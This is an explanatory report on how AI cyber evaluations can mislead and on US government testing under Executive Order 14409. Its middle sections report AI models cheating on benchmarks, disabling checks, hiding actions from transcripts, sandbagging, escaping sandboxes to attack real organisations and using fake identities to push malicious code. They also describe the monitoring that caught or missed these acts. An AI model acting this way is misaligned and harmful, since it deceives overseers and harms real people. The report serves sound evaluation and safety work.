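Developers train models on text from the internet, including solutions to old hacking puzzles. A model that has memorised an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks and can work out 40% of the rest. It will score 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4), or 52%, so the evaluator will overestimate its ability by 12 percentage points.

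This error, called training-data contamination, is hard to measure. Memorisation may explain only part of the drop in GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's newer set of flaws, because those flaws may also be harder to exploit. Keller, Steed and Bergman list how to measure the overlap between training data and test material as one of the field's open questions.

The best protection is to use tasks that can't have been in the model's training data, either because they are newer than that data or because the evaluator has never published them. CAISSI includes some private tasks in its version of CVE-Bench. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that benchmark builders share solutions only on request, so that the solutions are less likely to end up in training data.

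Outsiders can't check tasks that are kept secret. As a compromise, CAISSI suggests that the evaluator publish data on a representative sample of the tasks and keep the rest private. New tasks are also useful only for a short time, because a developer may include them in the training data for its next model once somebody publishes the solutions.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also look up the answer during the test, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for this and other kinds of cheating, and staff checked each apparent success by hand. NIST published the results.

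CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking an explicit rule or meaning to deceive anyone. The study separates "solution contamination", in which the model gets information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task.

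| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISSI's version) | Crashed the target by brute force instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |

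The Cybench figure is tiny compared with a sampling margin of 15 points. The CVE-Bench figure matters more, partly because CAISI found that the same loopholes helped several models. In a set of 15 tasks, one loophole can add almost 7 points to a model's score. It also puts a model that does the task as the evaluator intended at a disadvantage.

Successful cheating was rare, but attempts were common. All 14 models in one part of the study tried to guess Cybench answers on at least one task, and none succeeded. The study's *Background* section also describes a larger effect found by the evaluation company Scale AI. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the performance of models that could search the internet fell by about 15%.

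The results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it studied, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI says that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

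It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more on them. UK AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the developer's training methods matter at least as much as capability. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating.

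Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

CAISI recommends using AI reviewers to search every transcript for cheating. It starts with reviewers that flag too much, then has people discard the false alarms. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable, and combining several reduced the effect of one reviewer's mistakes. For tasks where cheating is common, CAISI suggests that a second model check each run and mark it as a failure if the tested model broke the rules.

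A test's rules have to be clear, and they shouldn't forbid normal work, because a rule that is too strict can make the score too low. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench stopped models from looking up any further information about the flaw, although a human researcher would often download the program's source code. Its new instructions allow this but forbid searching for existing attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

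A model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, just as people often drive more carefully during a driving test than they do a year later. It might deliberately perform badly on a test of capability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave unusually well on a test of conduct. Either way, the result would be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

The 2026 cases show that believing a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking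 would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

Testers should therefore treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. They add that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, because a person reading the transcript might accept them.

Good behaviour in a test is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. The models should also behave better outside tests if training is the reason, but may not if they noticed the test.

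Evaluators could look for this effect by making a scenario seem more or less realistic and checking whether the model behaves differently. They could also compare test results with records of ordinary use. These methods are much less settled than the statistics of sampling. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has asked NIST to support better methods.

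### Test environments that leak

If a test environment is not properly sealed, the score can be wrong because the model can find answers outside it or agents meant to work separately can help one another. An agent may also attack somebody's real computer. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed tests in which agents attacked real targets.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym without the safeguards used in the company's public products. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found previously unknown security flaws in a service connected to the test environment. They used the flaws to communicate with one another and reach the internet. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimate that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 agents took part in the attack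 on Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during it were among the 198 that its models had never solved. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI describes the agents' online searches for solutions as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

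Most of this effort could not have improved the agents' scores. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer they needed. OpenAI's version of the grader accepted any correct answer, so a run that cheated could have counted as a success unless somebody examined the transcript.

OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of this activity. The company repaired the affected service and restarted the tests by 8 July. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

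OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates, with hindsight, that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found in a later test that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less common.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mainly examined events between 7 and 13 July, and gave the company the right to remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of what it did, always on a small scale. Evaluators who rely on transcripts to catch cheating therefore need separate records that the agent can't alter, such as network logs.

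#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six runs, models had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The prompt described an offline simulation, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the test environment, had noticed that the internet connection was open.

Models therefore treated real computers as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.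 That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. The company found it while preparing transcripts for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

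#### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they did not have to escape the test environment. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

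In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

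In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. But the agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5. That 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would go out of scope elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

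#### Faulty environments or faulty models?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments for the failures at the AI companies and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. Anthropic's first three incidents fit this account well, because checking the internet connection would have exposed the problem. OpenAI's case fits less well because its agents used previously unknown flaws, though better monitoring could still have limited the damage.

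Security standards also don't explain why a model attacks people even though it can say that this would harm them. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a problem that is hard to fix. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributed the behaviour more to the people who had set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Either way, evaluators have to build test environments that stay safe when a model behaves badly.

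#### What secure testing now requires

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, noted in the same article that the technical failures differed but nobody was properly monitoring the agents in any of the cases. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

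Before a run starts, the evaluator has to test every route out of the environment, including any that belong to a supplier, and tell the model which systems it may attack. UK AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Agents should have no way to contact one another unless the test requires it.

Monitoring has to be able to flag or stop an action as it happens. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. UK AISI found that models often leave cheating out of their reasoning, so evaluators need to monitor actions as well.

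Siddik adds that the evaluator and any supplier should agree in advance who will notify victims and preserve the evidence. In Anthropic's case, the first two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Stricter controls on internet access can make a test understate what a model can do, as weak elicitation does. Real attackers use the internet, and CAISI found that models had legitimate reasons to use it during cyber tests, such as installing software and reading documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets models in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. A model might still do better with unrestricted access, so evaluators who limit access should report what the model could reach.

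## How does a test score become an estimate of risk?

An evaluator can avoid all these errors and still not know how much harm a model would do. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend on people and computers outside the test.

### From capability to harm

The harm a model does depends on who can use it. Mythos Preview scored far higher than GLM-5.2, but Anthropic chose who could use it, while any criminal could download GLM-5.2. Harm also depends on what a criminal could do without the model. If a free model or a hired specialist would do the job equally well, a new model adds little risk.

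For these reasons, high and low scores aren't equally strong evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. Failure is weaker evidence of safety if the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability.

Defenders can use AI too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on both exploiting a flaw and repairing it, in five software environments with no published solutions. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The largest gap was between average scores of 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two tasks are scored differently, so this gap isn't a difference in success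 rates. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample.

They also tested three systems on 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs, and GPT-5.5 in 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The newer model was much better at attacking these flaws but barely better at repairing them, which a test of attack alone would not have shown.

In 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), a different exploit worked after the defender had stopped the first one. This isn't the failure rate of finished patches, because the intervals aren't independent and some cover unfinished work. But it shows that blocking one attack is weak evidence of a complete repair.

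Most flaws never lead to a known attack. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. The more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

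In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity concludes that, so far, frontier models are more likely to help defenders. The 1% figure supports this only weakly, because a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to tell anyone, and some of the published flaws had been public for only weeks. The figure is better evidence that the number of flaws a model finds is a poor predictor of attacks.

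Risk also depends on how quickly defenders install patches. Joos adds that attackers are getting faster. Half of the flaws they exploit are now first attacked within 80 days of publication, compared with 120 days a year earlier. A hospital that takes 100 days to install patches used to finish before most of these first attacks and now finishes after most of them, so its risk has risen even if nobody has released a better model.

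### How developers and governments set thresholds

A threshold is meant to connect a score to a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends working backwards from the decision. The evaluator first establishes who will use the result and for what, then describes who might attack whom. The evaluator next identifies the capability that would make a critical difference to that attacker, and finally determines the level at which it becomes dangerous.

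In their example, an official deciding whether to allow a model's release worries that software developers at power plants and similar sites might attack their employers. These developers can already program and know the site, so testing whether the model could help with either would be little use. But they may not be able to move from one machine to another inside the network. The threshold could be a model that can write code to do this with a high probability of evading standard security products. Tests on a practice network without defenders, like the ones UK AISI used, couldn't show whether a model had crossed that threshold.

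Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two further practical difficulties. Testing the whole path to harm may be unethical or too expensive, so evaluators use proxy tasks that provide only indirect evidence. They also can't test constantly, so a model may cross the threshold between tests. Developers therefore leave a safety buffer by setting a lower pass mark, so that they have warning some months, or some amount of computing power, before the model is likely to reach the threshold.

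Jackson and colleagues find that companies' published cyber thresholds leave out much of what is needed to estimate risk. Many describe the help a model gives as "meaningful" or "significant" without quantifying it. They also treat danger as a yes-or-no question and include no probabilities. A few are more precise. Magic, an AI company, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta's refers to flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity but later dropped the figure.

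Another weakness is that many companies compare a new model with models already available, which is reasonable for measuring what one release adds but can hide how much risk builds up over many releases. If each release raises expected losses by 10%, ten releases multiply them by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though no single increase looks alarming. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Companies could see the total increase by also comparing each model with a world without AI.

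### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of a company's email filter, with a list of possible states and a probability for each. An arrow, called an edge, runs from one node to another that it influences. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on the AI's writing skill and the company's email filter, among other things.

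A study they cite shows why the filter belongs in the diagram. In it, 54% of recipients clicked the link in AI-written phishing messages, against 12% for ordinary phishing. The researchers also found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without false alarms. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 AI-written messages. With no filter, about 540 people click. With a filter as good as that detector, about 28 messages arrive and 15 people click, assuming the messages that get through are as persuasive as the rest. By comparison, 1,000 ordinary phishing messages with no filter would get 120 clicks. The filter greatly reduces the harm without changing how well the AI writes.

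Test results enter the network as evidence about particular nodes. Where data are scarce, experts supply a probability, and the modeller decides how many observations their opinion is worth. That decision can affect the estimate as much as the test results do. In an invented example, experts give AI-written malware a 30% chance of getting past a company's antivirus software, and the modeller counts this as 10 trials with 3 successes. A test then records 20 successes in 40 attempts. The combined estimate is (3 + 20) ÷ (10 + 40), or 46%. If the modeller had counted the opinion as 100 trials, the estimate would be (30 + 20) ÷ (100 + 40), or about 36%.

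The finished network gives a probability for each level of risk, for example low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence arrives, such as a better model or filter, the software recalculates every affected node. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which matters most, or start from a bad outcome and work back to its likely causes.

The method is still largely a proposal. Jackson and colleagues experimented only with small "toy" networks, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn an evaluation result into a probability. A government would need that step most. Data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, and security companies' reports may exaggerate threats that their products address. The network also cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which is a choice for society.

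### Putting a dollar figure on the risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates losses for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so the paper calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step.

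Small changes in these quantities compound because the quantities are multiplied together. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by 20%, the loss roughly doubles to $21 million. If it raises them by 50%, the loss is $51 million. Experts who differ modestly on each quantity can therefore reach very different totals.

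To connect these quantities to test scores, the researchers gave experts descriptions of tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The experts estimated, for example, how many groups would attack if AI could solve a given task. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

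The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'.

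The best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline's. The second reason suggests that some of the decrease comes from the method.

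The models also leave out two of the factors that separate capability from harm: limits on attackers' access to the AI and defenders' responses. Both omissions tend to make the estimates too high, while the cautious simulated experts may make them too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions most affect the result.

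### Do scores predict real attacks?

Records of attacks are too poor to check benchmark scores against. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies and found no public source with complete data. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches covered 22,052 security incidents, but it includes only incidents that somebody reported and investigated, and the organisations contributing data change from year to year.

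Even a good count wouldn't show what caused an increase. Jackson and colleagues cite figures showing that phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, from about 275,000 to 1.13 million. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain the whole rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

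Individual cases show that attackers can do serious harm with models that score modestly on benchmarks. In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The best 2025 results that Murray and colleagues used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

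Technical skill may also be a poor guide to which attackers are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of real AI-enabled attacks by the techniques used, and they say the patterns challenge the assumption that an attacker's sophistication, or range of techniques, shows how much risk they pose. Many benchmarks give higher scores for this kind of sophistication.

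*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should choose tests by their connection to real-world outcomes, not their technical novelty. Its example is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry grew out of a single leaked attack technique, but the damage also depended on North Korea's aims, the state of the computers in Britain's National Health Service, and the growth of Bitcoin, none of which a test of the technique alone would have measured.

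They propose a shared dataset of past operations that records the capabilities used in each, the target, its defences and the outcome. Researchers could then look for the bottlenecks that had limited attackers and model what would happen if AI removed them. If the most costly attacks usually began with a deceived employee, for instance, evaluators might test less for browser exploits and more for persuasion. Murray and colleagues found no benchmarks for such deception that met their criteria.

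The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked this kind of analysis eighth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their ten most important priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells evaluations to developers and governments, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring the company business. The dataset would be valuable whoever did the testing, but it would take time to build, and past attacks may be a poor guide to entirely new kinds.

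### An invented example of what a test is worth

Suppose an official has to decide whether a company may release a model. The figures that follow are invented. Before any test, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $500 million in losses. Restricting the model would prevent those losses but cost $20 million in lost benefits.

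Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of $50 million (10% of $500 million). Restricting it costs $20 million, so the official should restrict it. Restriction is cheaper whenever the chance of danger is above 4% (20 ÷ 500).

Now suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of dangerous models, and 80% specificity, meaning it clears 80% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous models and miss 10. It would clear 720 of the 900 safe models and wrongly flag 180. A flagged model would therefore have a 33% chance of being dangerous (90 ÷ 270), and a cleared model would have a 1.4% chance (10 ÷ 730).

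The official should now restrict the model after a positive result and release it after a negative one. Restriction happens 27% of the time, which adds $5.4 million to the expected cost. The 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model adds another $5 million. The test lowers the expected cost from $20 million to $10.4 million, so it is worth up to $9.6 million.

A test with 60% sensitivity would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous models. A model that tested negative would then have a 40 ÷ 760, or 5.3%, chance of being dangerous, which is still above 4%. The official would restrict the model whatever the result, so the test would have no value.

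| | 90% sensitivity | 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a positive result | 33% | 25% |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Best decision after a negative result | Release | Restrict |
| Expected cost with the test | $10.4 million | $20 million |
| Value of the test | $9.6 million | Nothing |

With these figures, the test has value only if its sensitivity exceeds 70%. Weak elicitation lowers sensitivity because dangerous models fail tests they could have passed, and leaked answers lower specificity because safe models appear dangerous. Nobody knows the sensitivity of a real cyber evaluation, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe.

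The example also assumes that restriction prevents the whole loss. If a rival would soon release a similar model anyway, restriction might prevent only half the loss. The official should then restrict only when the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ 250, or 8%.

What the official does without a test depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they act. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts this with Miotti and Wasil's view that developers should provide evidence that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries often must. In the example, restriction is cheaper until a good test clears the model, which supports Miotti and Wasil's view. If the initial chance of danger were 2%, release would be cheaper until a test flagged the model.

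### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Critics can fairly say that the 10% and the $500 million are guesses, and that calculating with them doesn't make them more accurate. People may even trust the result more than they should because it looks precise. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed with one another, which shows that this is a real problem.

The decision may not need precise inputs, however. With the better test and the same costs, the official should follow the result for any initial chance of danger between about 1% and 25%, so two officials who believed 2% and 20% would make the same decisions. The estimate of the loss can also be rough. If the initial chance is 10%, the test is useful for any loss between $60 million and about $1.5 billion. Above that, even the 1.4% chance of danger that remains after a pass is too high, and the official should restrict the model without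 paying for the test.

Setting a threshold without a risk model still requires guesses. A government that releases every model below a certain score is acting as if, for those models, the chance of danger multiplied by the resulting loss is smaller than the harm from restricting them. It may not realize it has made a judgment about all three quantities, and nobody can check that judgment. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Outside experts can't do this for the most consequential American threshold, the one for covered frontier models, because it is classified.

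Gekker and colleagues prefer thresholds based on capability because experts can agree fairly quickly on whether a model has passed a defined test. If experts have to estimate the risk after each test, they may still be arguing when the decision is due. The two approaches can work together. A government could use a risk model to choose the pass mark, publish the model's assumptions, and then apply the mark as written. It would need to revise the mark when those assumptions changed, for example when a comparable model became free to download or hospitals began to install patches faster.

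## Which US agency should test models?

Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. But CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, did most of the model testing that the US government has made public. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do this work. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use.

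### The case for government testing

People who want governments to test models usually begin by citing what governments know about attacks. The NSA's staff see attacks that never appear in public reports, so they could choose tests that resemble real ones. The agency's test tasks would also be secret, which would make them less likely to end up in a model's training data. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

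But an expert on attacks doesn't necessarily know how to test a model. An evaluator needs people who can build a sealed environment, get a model's best performance and spot cheating in a transcript, and AI companies compete for the same people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. Even so, Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff. The NSA's secret knowledge is a good reason for it to brief the testers, but they needn't work for the NSA.

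Government testers also have no AI model to sell, so unlike developers, they lose no sales if finding a dangerous capability delays a launch. But governments have other interests. In May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order a few hours before the ceremony. *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody." He said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. A tester whose superiors think this way may feel pressure to clear American models.

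The pressure can also work against a particular company. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

The last argument is that governments can act on a bad result, while an outside evaluator can usually only report it. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration let them return after working with Anthropic on their security. But this power may make companies less willing to volunteer their models for testing, since a bad score could lead to a ban.

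Some of the officials with this power also want to use the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA is already trying out versions of Mythos. The agency uses them to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well they find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, a skill that would also make the models dangerous in criminal hands.

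There is still a case for government testing despite these objections, because the alternative is to rely on developers and whatever access they choose to give outsiders. But the objections make the choice of agency very important.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House order of 2 June gave three officials 60 days to set up the testing scheme: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, which protects civilian federal systems). They had to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST's director). The order doesn't mention CAISI.

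**Benchmarking.** The officials develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on a federal standard.

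The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director, but doesn't need their agreement.

The NSA helps write the standard and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. If the NSA labels a model wrongly, the developer may face a delay and the government may waste effort. If it fails to label a dangerous model, that model may go on sale without the safeguards it needs.

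The NSA also has an interest in a lower threshold, because the label leads to a request for early access and the agency would see more models before release. This incentive may be weak, because the NSA can get access in other ways, as it has with Mythos. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the incentive has affected it.

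**Early access.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Under the order, this period comes before the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. For example, a company that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 31 March could give it to the government on 1 March. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's.

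Thirty days is enough for most automated benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISSI had one week for their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 and ran only some of their tests. An uplift study with hundreds of volunteers would probably take much longer than a month. An earlier version of Trump's order would have allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that version, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

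Developers and the government jointly choose the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model. Early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, but it is also commercially valuable, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists compares this with CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the agency set up in 2021 without publishing clear conditions for membership. Most of its first members were large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how to join. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a small water company, for example, could show that it qualifies.

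**No licensing.** Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer may therefore refuse to take part and still release its model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that this freedom is incomplete: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA can indeed apply the label without a developer's consent. But if the developer withholds a model until launch, the NSA can test it only afterwards, when early access is no longer possible.

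Ropes & Gray expects the scheme to become less voluntary over time. Once most large developers take part, customers may treat participation as a basic sign of care, and a company that stays out may have to explain why. The firm also warns that a foreign developer may hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that attackers could target federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models. The order also leaves unclear which organisation should do the technical work of building the benchmarks.

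### The framework completed in August

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would begin to use it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework. When asked about this, the official said that unclassified material isn't necessarily something "we are going to broadcast".

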